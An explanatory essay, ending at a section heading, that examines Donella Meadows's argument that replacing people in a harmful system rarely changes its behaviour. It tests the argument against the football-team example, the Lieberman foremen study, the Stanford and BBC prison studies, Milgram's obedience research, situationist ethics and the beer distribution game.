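# Donella Meadows on System Structure and Why Replacing Bad Actors Rarely Changes Harmful Behaviour

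## What Meadows claimed, and the system terms it rests on

Donella Meadows (1941–2001) was an American scientist and writer who worked in system dynamics, a method for studying how the parts of a company, a fishery or an economy affect one another over time. She argued that many lasting harms come from the way a system is built, so putting new people into the same positions tends to change little. She made this argument most fully in *Thinking in Systems* (Meadows, 2009), an introduction for readers without mathematics. She finished a draft in 1993, and it circulated informally for years before her colleagues at the Sustainability Institute, which she founded, published it in 2008, after her death. A British printing followed in 2009.

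### Her training and work

Meadows came to social questions from the natural sciences. As Webb (2001) recalls in *Donella (Hager) Meadows ’63*, a remembrance for their college, she took a chemistry degree at Carleton in 1963 and a doctorate in biophysics at Harvard in 1968. She then spent four years as a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Jay Forrester, the founder of system dynamics. In a paper that grew out of testimony to a congressional subcommittee on urban growth, Forrester (1971) started from the premise that the human mind is not adapted to working out what social systems will do, and offered newer methods as the remedy.

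At MIT, Meadows joined the team that built World3, a computer model of population and economic growth on a finite planet. She was lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which presented the results to the public and warned that continual growth could severely damage the ecosystems and societies that support human life. The Academy for Systems Change's *Donella Meadows Project* puts its sales at more than nine million copies in 26 languages. Hecox, in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, called it one of the most controversial academic studies of the century, and doubts about the model have lasted. *Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, examines the model's 150 equations and reports no greater confidence in its power to predict. Those doubts concern global forecasts, whereas her argument about replacing people does not use World3, so a reader can reject the forecasts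 and still accept the argument.

Meadows taught at Dartmouth College from 1972 until her death, and for fifteen years she wrote a weekly newspaper column. *Thinking in Systems* reads like the column, with short examples, strong verbs and few numbers. The editor, Diana Wright, restructured the manuscript after Meadows died. Meadows warned in the preface that the book was "biased and incomplete", since it gave only the core of the theory in the language of one school. It seems unwise to rely heavily on a single adverb in such a text, and points she repeats across several passages are better evidence of what she meant.

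### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

A stock is an amount that has accumulated, and a flow is the rate at which something fills or drains it. Meadows explains both with a bathtub. Her tub holds 50 gallons and drains at 5 gallons a minute with the faucet shut. When about half the water has gone, someone opens the faucet to 5 gallons a minute. The level stops falling and stays where it is, although water is still running through. The equation behind the example is

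stock(t) = stock(t − dt) + (inflow − outflow) × dt

where dt is one time step, here a minute. The level rises when the total inflow exceeds the total outflow and falls when it is smaller. When the two are equal, the level holds.

People most often forget that stocks take time to change, even when their flows change quickly. A bathtub still takes minutes to fill after someone turns the faucet in a second. In an essay on writing for newspapers, Meadows (1989) described spending a whole column on one example: a government that reduces its deficit, a flow, still adds to its debt, a stock, only more slowly. Stocks need not be physical. In her essay on where to intervene in a system, reprinted in the journal Solutions, she described the public's trust in officials as something that corruption lowers and experience of a well-functioning government raises.

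A feedback loop is a chain of causes by which a stock affects its own flows. The bathtub has one when somebody watches the level and adjusts the faucet to keep the water at a chosen mark. This is a balancing loop, which resists change and pulls the stock towards a goal. Some balancing loops work without anyone running them. In an example from Meadows' appendix, a cup of coffee cools each minute by a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's. In a room at 18°C, coffee that starts at 100°C cools by 8.2 degrees in the first minute, 7.4 in the second, and less in each minute after that.

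A reinforcing loop amplifies change. The tub has none, so Meadows uses the example of a savings account, where the bank adds interest to the balance and the larger balance earns more interest. After twelve years, $100 becomes $126.82 at 2 percent and $313.84 at 10 percent. Real systems usually have several loops of both kinds acting on the same stock, and their behaviour can change abruptly when a different loop becomes the strongest.

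Systems also have delays. Even an attentive bather needs a moment to judge the depth and turn the faucet. A bather who could see only the level of five minutes ago would leave the water running too long, then keep it off too long, so the level would swing above and below the mark even if the bather acted sensibly throughout.

Delays also make it hard to judge a newcomer. Meadows complained in her 1989 essay that people were already calling perestroika, Mikhail Gorbachev's programme of Soviet reform, a failure after three years because they didn't understand how long it takes to renew a nation's factories, soils and workforce. An official who makes the right change can appear to have done nothing for years, and can also get credit for a predecessor's work. Any study that measures results soon after a replacement has this problem.

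Meadows defines a system's structure as its interlocking stocks, flows and feedback loops. She says reformers should redesign information, incentives, goals and constraints, so her argument depends on a broader definition of structure that also includes delays, information channels, rules and goals.

She often introduced the idea to students with a Slinky, a loose metal spring sold as a toy. She rested it on one palm, held it from above with the other hand, and took the lower hand away. The spring bounced. When she asked why, the students said it was because of her hand. She then did the same with the box the toy came in, and the box hung there without bouncing. Taking the hand away had only released a behaviour already latent in the spring.

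The spring demonstration shows well that structure matters, but it doesn't show that people don't, because the hand was the same both times and only the object changed. Finding out how much the hand matters requires keeping the spring and changing the hand. In an organisation, that means keeping the post (a position with its information, incentives, goals and constraints) and changing the person who holds it. The difference in results is the person effect.

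### The football team with new players

Meadows described a system as consisting of elements, interconnections and a function or purpose. The elements of a football team include the players, coach, field and ball. Its interconnections are the rules of the game, the coach's strategy, the players' communication and the laws of physics. Its purpose may be to win, have fun, get exercise or make millions of dollars.

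Meadows infers a system's purpose from its behaviour, not from stated goals. If a government proclaims its interest in the environment but puts little money or effort into protecting it, environmental protection is not its purpose. A system can also persistently produce results that nobody in it wants. Her example is drug addiction and crime, which she traces to the combined actions of people in psychological pain, farmers and dealers and bankers who want to earn money, governments that ban the drugs, and neighbours who would rather protect themselves than help addicts recover.

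Meadows imagines changing a system's elements, interconnections and purpose one at a time to see how much each matters. A football team is still recognisably a football team after every player is replaced. A university keeps its character as its students and, more slowly, its professors change, and General Motors and the US Congress keep theirs through a complete turnover of members. Changing the interconnections has a larger effect. If the same players follow the rules of basketball, they are playing a different game. Changing the purpose, say from winning to losing, also has a larger effect, even if every player and rule stays the same. She concludes that changing the elements "usually has the least effect on the system".

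Midway through this passage, she adds in brackets that the team with new players "may play much better or much worse", because particular elements can be important. For a question about harm, this is probably the most important sentence in the passage.

Replacing the players can change a system's results even though it remains the same kind of system. A school with entirely new teachers is still a school, but its pupils may learn far more or far less. People who want to end a harm care about the results, and the football team example offers little support for the claim as it applies to results.

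A school video lesson from MIT BLOSSOMS, in the same tradition, contains a similar concession. It uses nearly the same three-part definition and has students act out a recycling system by passing balls along. Although everyone has the same instructions, the balls take a slightly different route in each group because people decide differently in the same situation.

### The wording of the claim

Meadows makes her main statement of the claim in chapter 4, in a passage on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people choose reasonably within limited information, time and attention but do not find the best choice overall. The idea was already familiar in her field. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, had described the field's models as attempts to portray and unravel the consequences of bounded rationality.

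Meadows asks readers to imagine taking the place of someone whose behaviour never made sense to them, as when a critic of government joins it or a labourer becomes a manager. The newcomer now works under the limits of the post. They might remember how things looked from outside and transform the system, but Meadows calls that "distinctly unlikely". She writes that replacing the person in such a position "is not likely to make much difference", and that blaming the individual "rarely helps" bring about a better outcome.

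These statements describe what usually happens and how large the effect is. Two pages later she writes more bluntly that where individually reasonable decisions do not serve the whole, "putting new actors into the same system will not improve the system's performance". This covers only systems that already turn reasonable decisions into bad results. Even so, "will not improve" is a much stronger claim than "not likely to make much difference", and she does not argue for it. The pages in between discuss better information and markets, and contain no new evidence about replacing people.

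Chapter 5 is about system traps, Meadows's name for common structures that keep producing a harmful pattern, such as escalation or addiction. She writes that people often blame particular actors for damage that results from the structure. She says the usual responses, including blaming, disciplining and firing, "will not fix structural problems".

Read strictly, the claim that firing people will not fix a structural problem is close to true by definition, if a structural problem is one that the structure produces whoever holds the posts. A reformer needs to know whether the problem at hand is of that kind. Meadows advises looking at the history of the system, because a pattern that persists for a long time probably has a mechanism behind it. A harm that outlasts several holders of a post is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of a structural cause, since the same sort of person may have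 won the post each time.

Later writers have sometimes dropped her qualifiers. London Business School's *in the middle of a change reaction* concludes from the same principle that individuals should not be blamed for behaving suboptimally. Meadows claimed only that blame rarely helps, and she added that understanding why people act narrowly does not excuse them.

### Three readings

Her sentences allow at least three claims of different strength:

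- Replacement changes nothing. Results stay the same whoever holds the post. A single well-measured person effect would refute this.
- Replacement changes less than redesign does. New people make some difference, and new information, rules or goals make a larger one. A proper test needs both kinds of change, measured on the same outcome.
- Replacement changes little unless the newcomer also alters the rules or goals. Here the useful comparison is between newcomers who have the power to do that and newcomers who do not.

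Only the two blunt sentences support the claim that replacement changes nothing, and the remark about the football team contradicts it. In her 1989 essay, Meadows also listed "Individuals cannot make any difference" among the common assumptions she considered partly or wholly false. She was writing about public attitudes in general, though, not about people who take over a post, so the line is weaker evidence against the claim than it first seems.

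Meadows herself makes an exception for newcomers who change a system's rules or goals. She writes that elements are often the least important part "unless changing an element also results in changing relationships or purpose", and she has national leaders in mind. But as a claim about results, this exception is too narrow for her own example of a team, because new players can make a team much better without changing any rules.

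That leaves the comparison with redesign, which fits nearly everything she wrote on the subject. It matches "usually has the least effect" and "not likely to make much difference", and it explains why she moves directly from replacing people to restructuring information and incentives. It is also the hardest of the three to test, because she gave no figures for the effect of either replacement or redesign. She also thought it "an unsystemic question" to ask which part of a system matters most, because the parts all interact. New rules work only through the people who follow them, and a capable newcomer may succeed under one set of rules and fail under another.

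## How a post shapes the decisions of whoever holds it

Meadows expects redesigning a system to do more than replacing the people in it, because a newcomer would act much as the previous holder of the post did. She explains this with bounded rationality, an idea proposed by the political scientist and economist Herbert Simon. In *Why Systems Surprise Us*, the fourth chapter of *Thinking in Systems*, she applies it to posts, arguing that two people who work under the same limits will tend to decide alike.

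### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Economists had usually assumed that a decision-maker knows all the options, can work out what follows from each, and picks the best. Simon thought real people could not do this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed a simpler procedure. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, meaning a standard for what is good enough, looks at options one after another, and takes the first that meets it. If u(x) is the value of option x and A is the aspiration level, the search stops at the first x for which

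u(x) ≥ A

Someone selling a house, for example, can set a price, accept an offer that reaches it, and otherwise wait, without knowing every offer that might come. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Simon called this procedure satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

Because decision-makers stop searching early, the order in which they see options affects their choice. In an organisation, a person's post largely determines which proposals they see and which they see first.

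Meadows stresses that people lack information. People fishing don't know how many fish there are, or how many fish others will catch that day. Firms don't know what their competitors plan to invest, so they systematically invest too much or too little. She adds that people misread even the information they have, giving too much weight to recent events and shutting out unwelcome news. Where everyone shares these failings, they support her argument, because a replacement would have them too.

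Simon also placed some of the limits inside the person. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he listed skills, habits, values and knowledge among the things that bound rational choice, and all of these vary from person to person. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the environment as one blade and the actor's mental capacities as the other. Meadows writes that an actor's bounded rationality is "determined by" the conditions around that actor, which leaves out the part of Simon's theory that gives reason to expect differences between holders of the same post.

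Simon thought that posts shape perception. In *Selective Perception*, Dearborn and Simon (1958) gave 23 managers from one company the same case history of a steel firm and asked what problem a new president should tackle first. Five of the six sales managers named sales, compared with five of the other 17. Since they had all read the same material, the difference lay in what they noticed. But the groups were very small, and people who already notice sales may be more likely to go into sales. In *Selectivity and Selective Perception*, Walsh (1988) found little sign of such narrowing in a larger group of managers.

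### The critic in the criticised post

Meadows names six things that influence an actor: information, incentives, disincentives, goals, stresses and constraints. One newcomer in her thought experiment is an environmental critic of big business who ends up making environmental decisions for a big business. She gives no details, but suppose the critic has campaigned for years against a paper mill that discharges waste into a river, and the mill now hires the critic as its environmental manager.

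A campaigner who becomes a manager immediately starts working from different information. Instead of seeing dead fish and hearing from people who live downstream, they get monthly discharge figures, cost estimates and legal advice.

The incentives may be a bonus for staying within budget and passing inspections, with nothing extra for keeping the river cleaner than the law requires. The disincentives are more immediate. If the manager stops the production line, the production director will call within the hour, whereas the damage from letting it run falls on strangers, perhaps months later.

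In Meadows's account, each actor compares the state of the system with a goal and acts on the gap. Suppose the mill discharges 90 tonnes a year, its permit allows 100, and the campaigner wanted 20. The campaigner saw a gap of 70 tonnes. A manager whose job is to comply with the permit sees no gap, so the balancing loop that would have cut the discharge does nothing. This can happen even if the campaigner becomes the manager and cares about the river as much as ever.

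Stresses make satisficing more likely. A manager with forty decisions to make in a week will take the first acceptable option for most of them, often whatever the mill did last year. Constraints also rule out some options, such as closing the mill, rewriting its contracts or spending money the board has not approved.

It seems very plausible that the critic will now behave more like a manager than a campaigner, but it's less clear that the critic will behave like the previous manager. One holder of the post might ask the people downstream for reports, spend the year's spare money on a filter and press the board for a target below the permit. Another, with the same six inputs but different decision rules, might do none of this. Meadows's thought experiment moves one person between two posts, so it cannot show how much difference it makes who holds a given post.

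### Workers who became foremen

Meadows's examples also don't distinguish between a post changing only what people do and a post changing their attitudes. A financier who overinvests in a boom is responding to the figures and pressures of the moment, and may hold the same opinions as before. A new manager who comes to see workers as a cost rather than as partners has changed attitude.

It matters to reformers whether a post changes only the newcomer's situation or their attitudes as well. If only the situation has changed, the newcomer's conduct should change back when the situation does, and a newcomer who still dislikes the harm may welcome new rules. A newcomer whose attitudes have also changed may defend the arrangement they once attacked.

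*The Effects of Changes in Roles on the Attitudes of Role Occupants* (1956), by the social psychologist Seymour Lieberman, comes close to a direct test, outside the laboratory, of Meadows's case of the labourer who joins management. In the autumn of 1951, nearly all the factory workers at a home appliance company in the American Midwest, about 2,350 people, filled in a questionnaire about management and the union. Over the following months the company made 23 of them foremen, and 35 became union stewards, mostly by election. At the end of 1952 Lieberman surveyed these two groups again, along with workers who had stayed in their jobs and were matched to them on background and earlier attitudes.

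The new foremen's attitudes had shifted towards management. About 70 percent of them had a better opinion of the company as a place to work than before, compared with a little under half of the matched workers. The new stewards' attitudes had shifted towards the union, but not as much. Lieberman pointed out that a foreman leaves the workbench altogether, while a steward's duties are part-time. The stewards therefore kept much of their old situation, so their smaller change is roughly what Meadows would predict.

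Business then fell off and the company needed fewer foremen. By 1954 eight of the 23 were ordinary workers again, 12 were still foremen, and the rest had left. In 1951, one of the eight who went back had opposed giving the union more say over work standards. Five opposed it as foremen, and only one did after returning to the shop floor. Of the 12 who stayed foremen, four had opposed it in 1951, and all 12 did in both later surveys. The reversal was less complete on other questions. In 1951, two of the eight had called the company a good place to work. Six did as foremen, and four did afterwards. Fourteen stewards had also become ordinary workers again, and their attitudes did not revert as clearly, perhaps because they had changed less to begin with.

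This is good evidence that people's attitudes change to fit the post they hold. Because Lieberman had measured the same people beforehand, the new foremen's views cannot be explained simply by management promoting people who already agreed with it. The partial return to earlier views also suggests that much of the change lasts only while the person holds the post.

The findings call for caution, partly because management chose the foremen and may have picked people who were ready to change. A demoted foreman also has reason to resent the company for the demotion itself, whatever effect the job has on attitudes. The researchers had to identify respondents to follow them through three surveys, so a new foreman may have written what the company would like to read. Eight people is also a very small group.

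The larger limit is that Lieberman measured opinions. He did not record whether the new foremen ran their sections as the old ones had, or whether some ran them much better than others. His study supports Meadows's argument about changed attitudes, but it doesn't measure how much difference the individual foreman made.

### The Stanford prison experiment

Meadows reported that her own students, when they played fishers or government ministers in simulations, overfished or favored industry over people. She also cited the Stanford prison experiment as evidence of how fast attitudes can change, writing that participants took on the attitudes and behaviour of guards and prisoners "in an amazingly short time".

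In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo recruited 24 young men for a study of prison life. He randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in the basement of Stanford's psychology department. Some guards became cruel, several prisoners showed signs of distress, and Zimbardo stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He and his colleagues described the guards' aggression as a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and using the power that came with it. They stressed that nobody had trained the guards. On this reading, ordinary people will turn cruel when placed in a cruel post. By 2007 Zimbardo was using the study to explain corporate fraud, military torture, cult behaviour and genocide, according to *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, an article from the University of Melbourne.

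In the Stanford prison experiment, the best-known study of the power of roles, guards who held the same post behaved differently. Reicher and Haslam (2006), in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, pointed out that by Zimbardo's own account some guards exploited their power, some were tough but fair, and others sided with the prisoners. This variety is a sign that who the guards were also affected how they behaved.

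The claim that the guards acted without direction has fared worse. Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher, examined the experiment's archive and interviewed participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had given the guards precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners. The experimenters had not told the guards that the guards were also subjects, so the guards could think of themselves as helping to run the study. Much of the regime came from a prison simulation that students in one of Zimbardo's classes had carried out three months earlier. Le Texier also found that the data were incomplete and that participants almost never forgot they were in an experiment.

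In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel (2019) examined a recording from the same archive, which Le Texier had brought to their attention, in which the student who served as the prison's warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. They also quote a 1972 interview in which Zimbardo said "I trained the guards" and described himself and the guards as united against the prisoners. They conclude that leadership, more than the role alone, produced the cruelty, because the experimenters had persuaded the guards that harshness served a worthy cause.

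An Australian experiment from 1979 suggests the same thing. Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams set up mock prisons and instructed the guards to follow an authoritarian, a democratic or a participatory approach. Haslam and colleagues report that only the authoritarian instructions led to anything like the Stanford behaviour. The guards had the same title in every version, so the difference came from their instructions. This fits Meadows's argument rather well, since instructions are part of what she would redesign.

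### The BBC prison study

In December 2001 Reicher and Haslam built another mock prison, in a film studio north of London, and the BBC filmed the experiment. They screened 332 applicants and chose 15 well-adjusted men. They sorted the men into groups of three with similar levels of racism, authoritarianism and support for social hierarchy, then randomly picked one man from each of the five groups to be a guard. The other ten were prisoners, one of whom joined late.

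The guards had keys, better food, a surveillance system and the power to put prisoners in isolation or on bread and water. The experimenters told them to keep the institution running smoothly and banned violence, but otherwise let them decide how to do it.

Reicher and Haslam had expected the guards to identify with their position from the start. Instead, several guards were uneasy about using authority, and they could not agree on how to run the place. In one confrontation, a prisoner threw down his plate and demanded better food, and his cellmates added their own demands. Some guards wanted to punish them and others wanted to make concessions, until one guard ended the dispute by granting a cigarette. On the evening of the sixth day, prisoners broke out of their cell and occupied the guards' quarters, and the regime collapsed.

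The participants then set up a self-governing commune. It worked well at first but had no way of handling members who broke its rules. Within two days a former guard and three former prisoners were planning a harsher regime with themselves in charge, and the commune's supporters were losing the will to resist.

The guards' behaviour is evidence against the idea that a post with power over others reliably makes its holders cruel. But the study doesn't show that posts have little effect on behaviour. For the first three days, the experimenters let the prisoners believe that good behaviour could earn them promotion to guard, and several worked hard for it. After one promotion, the experimenters announced that there would be no more, and the remaining prisoners soon began to act together against the guards. They were the same people, but a change in one rule seems to have altered what they did.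 This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study had no second prison where promotion stayed open, and the prisoners might have organised by then anyway.

The selection of participants complicates any comparison with Stanford. Reicher and Haslam chose men with low scores on authoritarianism. Zimbardo had advertised for a study of "prison life". *Revisiting the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Carnahan and McFarland, 2007) compared advertisements with and without those words and found that the prison wording drew more aggressive and less empathetic volunteers. Zimbardo objected that the British participants knew they would be on television, which gave the guards a good reason not to look like bullies. Meadows could fairly reply that the audience was part of the guards' post.

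Researchers from both studies later agreed on some points in a joint statement, *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018). They said each study was best seen as a one-off demonstration, not a traditional experiment, and attributed what happened to many factors, including roles, leadership, group pressure and individual differences. They also said they had no definitive evidence that any of the signatories had committed fraud.

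Le Texier's dispute with Zimbardo and Haney continued after they published a reply to his criticisms. *The SPE Remains Debunked* (Le Texier, 2020) answered that their reply contained no new information and that none of Zimbardo's responses mentioned the earlier student experiment. *American Psychologist* rejected this answer, partly because it added little and partly because its tone was not "sufficiently collegial".

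Without the Stanford study, Meadows loses her most dramatic evidence that a post can transform a person within days. Her classroom games can't replace it, because she gives no figures for them and students who know that a game is meant to teach them about overfishing may behave as they think the teacher expects. That participants did what was expected of them is also one of the oldest objections to the Stanford study. Lieberman's foremen are better evidence, but they changed over months, and they adopted ordinary managerial opinions rather than becoming cruel.

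The archival findings weaken Meadows's main argument less, because it rests on information, incentives and goals, and she mentions the prison in only one sentence. The findings even put more weight on instructions and goals, which she counts among the things to redesign. In any case, the Stanford study could not have settled whether replacing people changes behaviour, because Zimbardo did not replace a cruel guard with another man.

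### Whether character is stable enough to matter

The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), used this kind of research to argue that people's conduct depends far more on their situation, and far less on lasting traits, than most of us believe. They were criticising virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle in which a good person has stable traits, such as honesty and courage, that show across very different situations. If few people have such traits, looking for a better person to fill a post is a poor way to prevent harm. Harman drew roughly that conclusion, suggesting that we should worry less about building character and more about arranging institutions so that people don't end up in situations where they will act badly.

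Their best-known evidence is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience at Yale in the early 1960s. Haslam and Reicher (2012) observe in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* that Milgram's and Zimbardo's work has dominated the psychology of tyranny. Milgram told each volunteer to give a "learner" in another room an electric shock for every wrong answer, going up in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men went to 450 volts.

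Milgram then varied the situation. In one version two other "teachers", also actors, refused to continue partway through, and only four of 40 participants went to the end.

These figures allow a rough comparison of how replacement and redesign affect obedience. In Milgram's experiment, 14 of the 40 men refused at some point, so if another volunteer had replaced one of the 26 who obeyed, there was about a 35 percent chance that the new man would refuse. Redesigning the situation by adding two colleagues who refused had a much larger effect, with about 90 percent of the men stopping. But if Milgram had replaced all 40 men with 40 others drawn in the same way, he should have expected about the same number to obey. Replacement helps here only if it is aimed at the people who do the harm, or if someone can tell beforehand who will refuse.

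Researchers still dispute why people obeyed. Haslam and colleagues reinterpret the studies as they did the Stanford experiment. They argue that participants were more willing to continue the more they identified with the experimenter and his scientific aims, and when he said the experiment required it rather than simply ordering them to go on. On this account, the situation did not fully control the volunteers, but the experimenter still supplied their goal.

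The situationists also rely on a study from the 1920s, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal in different settings. The average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A child who cheated in class might well pass up a chance to steal money. Doris concluded that people have "local" traits, tied to particular circumstances, and seldom have broad ones such as honesty.

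Gopal Sreenivasan replied in *Errors about Errors* (2002) that the researchers had decided for themselves which acts counted as dishonest. A child who pockets a few coins that seem to belong to nobody may not consider it stealing. If the child and the observer see the act differently, inconsistent scores don't show that the child lacks a consistent standard. Sreenivasan also objected to judging a trait by single occasions, because a trait is a tendency that appears over many.

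Rachana Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), argued that the situationists were attacking the wrong idea of character. They treat a trait as an isolated habit of acting in a typical way, such as helping. In the Aristotelian tradition, character includes how a person reasons about everything at stake. Milgram's volunteers had to weigh a stranger's pain against their promise to cooperate and their trust in a scientist who seemed to know what he was doing. On this view, weighing these badly is a fault of character, so it doesn't prove that character doesn't exist. Virtue theorists can add that full virtue was always supposed to be rare, so it is no surprise that most people fail a hard test.

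Kamtekar's reply defends the concept of character well, but it is less reassuring to someone filling a post. If virtue is rare and hard to recognise in advance, an institution that depends on finding it is in trouble. Sreenivasan's point about single occasions is more useful here, because someone in a post faces similar decisions repeatedly. Even Doris accepts that people behave consistently when the same circumstances recur, which is all a person effect requires. For example, an official can handle public money carefully year after year despite being a negligent parent.

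Small tendencies also add up. If any two decisions by the same person correlate at r, then two averages, each taken over k decisions, correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.23 and k at 20, the result is 0.86. A tendency that barely shows in one act can therefore separate people quite reliably over a term in office. But the formula covers only how stable the ranking of people is, and the ranking can be stable even when their results differ little.

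## The beer game: one supply chain, different players

The Beer Distribution Game, or beer game, is a classroom game from MIT in which many people do the same job under the same conditions, something organisations rarely allow. Every team runs an identical supply chain, so researchers can see how much results differ between people in the same post. Teachers use the game to show how people who each decide sensibly can produce a bad result together, which makes it a natural test of Meadows's argument.

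### How the game works

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Beer travels down the chain to the retailer's customers, and orders travel up it. Each week a player receives a delivery, looks at the order from the next company down and ships as much of it as the stock allows. Whatever the player cannot ship becomes a backlog, which the player still owes. The player then decides how much to order from the next company up, or how much to brew if the player runs the factory. This is the only decision players make in the game.

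Beer arrives four weeks after a player orders it, or three at the factory, and later if the supplier has run out. Each week, a case in stock costs the team $0.50 and a case of backlog costs $1.00, so players want to keep stock low without running short. They are not allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

At the start each player has 12 cases, and four cases a week flow through every stage. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week until the game ends. This increase is the only outside disturbance to the chain.

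### What the players did

John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, collected the records of 48 games for *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became an article in *Management Science* (Sterman, 1989). The players were students, managers and senior executives. They kept their accounts by hand, and Sterman discarded the games with serious accounting errors, leaving 11 games and 44 players. Teams with the largest swings made slightly more errors, so the remaining games slightly overstate how well the players did.

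The perfect way to play is too complex to calculate, so Sterman used a computer to find the lowest costs that a simple ordering rule could achieve with the information the players had. The teams' costs averaged ten times that amount.

The games went wrong in much the same way. The retailer's stock ran down first, followed by the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players ordered more and more as their backlogs grew, and those backlogs reached an average maximum of 35 cases. Then the beer they had ordered arrived, and a few weeks later stocks reached an average peak of 40 cases. Customers had raised their orders by four cases a week. The factory's orders rose on average from four cases to a peak of 32, an increase seven times as large. This growth in order swings from the customer end of a supply chain to the factory end is called the bullwhip effect.

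After each game, the players sketched what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a climb to somewhere between 12 and 40 cases, followed by a collapse. Many were shocked when they learned the actual orders, and some didn't believe them. They had blamed customers for swings that they and their teammates had produced. When asked how they could do better, many wanted better forecasts of demand. But a player who keeps reordering beer that hasn't arrived yet would order too much even with a perfect forecast.

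These findings fit Meadows's argument well, and Sterman drew a similar conclusion. Individual players ordered in quite different ways, yet the games looked strikingly alike, so he suggested that an organisation's overall behaviour may depend rather little on how its members decide. But as with Meadows's football team, games that follow a similar pattern can still have very different results.

### The ordering rule

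Sterman proposed that players decide roughly like this:

orders = expected demand + a × (S′ − stock − b × supply line)

The result cannot fall below zero. The supply line is the beer that a player has ordered but not yet received, and stock means inventory minus any backlog. S′ is the player's target, a is the fraction of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and b is the share of the supply line that the player counts. The rule accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in players' orders when it was fitted to each player separately.

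The best value of b is 1, which means counting everything already on order, but the players averaged 0.34. Only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of what they had on order. Sterman compares players who make this mistake to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes until the first one arrives.

A small example shows how much b matters. Suppose a wholesaler sells eight cases a week and wants 12 in stock but has none. Three earlier orders of eight cases each are on their way, so the supply line is 24 cases. Let a be 1, and assume the supplier never runs out.

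A player with b = 1 sets S′ at 36, which is the 12 cases wanted in stock plus the 24 on the way. The first order is 8 + (36 − 0 − 24) = 20. A week later the supply line has grown to 36, so the gap is zero and the order is 8. A player with b = 0 sets S′ at 12 and also starts with 8 + (12 − 0) = 20. The next week the shelf is still empty, so this player keeps ordering 20 until the first large delivery arrives in week 5.

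| Week | Stock if b = 1 | Order if b = 1 | Stock if b = 0 | Order if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 8 | 36 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 48 | 0 |

The player with b = 0 has bought the missing 12 cases four times. They then order nothing until week 13, run out again in week 15, and by week 17 owe 12 cases and order 32. Customers have bought eight cases a week throughout. Real players usually close only part of the gap each week, which makes the swings smaller.

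### Better players in the same chain

The rule makes it possible to compare people who held the same post. In a team called Grizzly, the factory player ignored the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, the factory player's rose from 4 to 50, nearly three times the increase. In a team called Suds, the factory player counted the whole supply line. The Suds distributor was more erratic, with orders peaking at 50, but the factory's orders rose by only 85 percent as much as the distributor's. The person in the post therefore had a large effect, since the Grizzly factory player made the swings in orders worse and the Suds player dampened them.

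The benchmark is a bigger problem for Meadows. It has the same four posts, delays, costs and limits on information as the teams. Only the numbers in its ordering rule are better, because the rule counts the whole supply line and closes the whole gap every week. Total costs fall by about nine-tenths. If four people who ordered like that replaced a typical team, the chain would perform far better without a redesign. Meadows's bluntest sentence, that new actors in the same system will not improve its performance, is therefore false for this chain.

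The benchmark probably overstates how well the hypothetical newcomers would do, because Sterman chose its numbers with hindsight, trying many combinations on the same demand pattern that the players faced. Good players were also rare. Only 5 of 44 counted more than two-thirds of the supply line, so if an employer drew four replacements at random from the same pool, the chance that all four would do so is (5/44)⁴, or about 1 in 6,000.

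Meadows thus seems close to right about ordinary turnover, where one typical person replaces another. Her claim fails when somebody can pick or train people for the specific skill the job requires.

### Are decision rules part of the structure?

A defender of Meadows could reply that the benchmark does change the structure, because it changes the decision rules. Sterman treats the stocks and flows and the manager's decision rule as separate parts of the problem. But he also points out that a player who compares stock with a target creates a balancing loop, and that a player who counts the supply line creates another. Meadows counted feedback loops as structure, so by her definition a player with b = 0 leaves out a loop that a player with b = 1 includes.

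If decision rules count as structure, the claim that new people don't help unless the structure changes could never be false, because any newcomer who decided better would have changed the structure by doing so. Hiring a more careful wholesaler would count as structural reform. The claim would then give a manager no help in deciding whether to spend money on recruitment or on redesign.

A more useful definition of structure includes the delays, costs, information channels and written rules, but excludes what a particular person does with them. The claim that structure causes behaviour can then be tested, and the beer game is evidence against its strongest version.

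Some cases, such as the use of an ordering formula, fall between a change of player and a change of structure. Once a company writes the formula into its procedures or software, everyone who takes the post has to follow it, and it becomes one of the system's rules. But if a wholesaler merely happens to order that way, the company loses the benefit when the wholesaler leaves.

Why nearly everyone makes the same mistake still needs explaining. If a player's position in the chain causes it, by hiding what customers want or how much stock other players hold, then better information should correct it.

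### When everyone knows the demand

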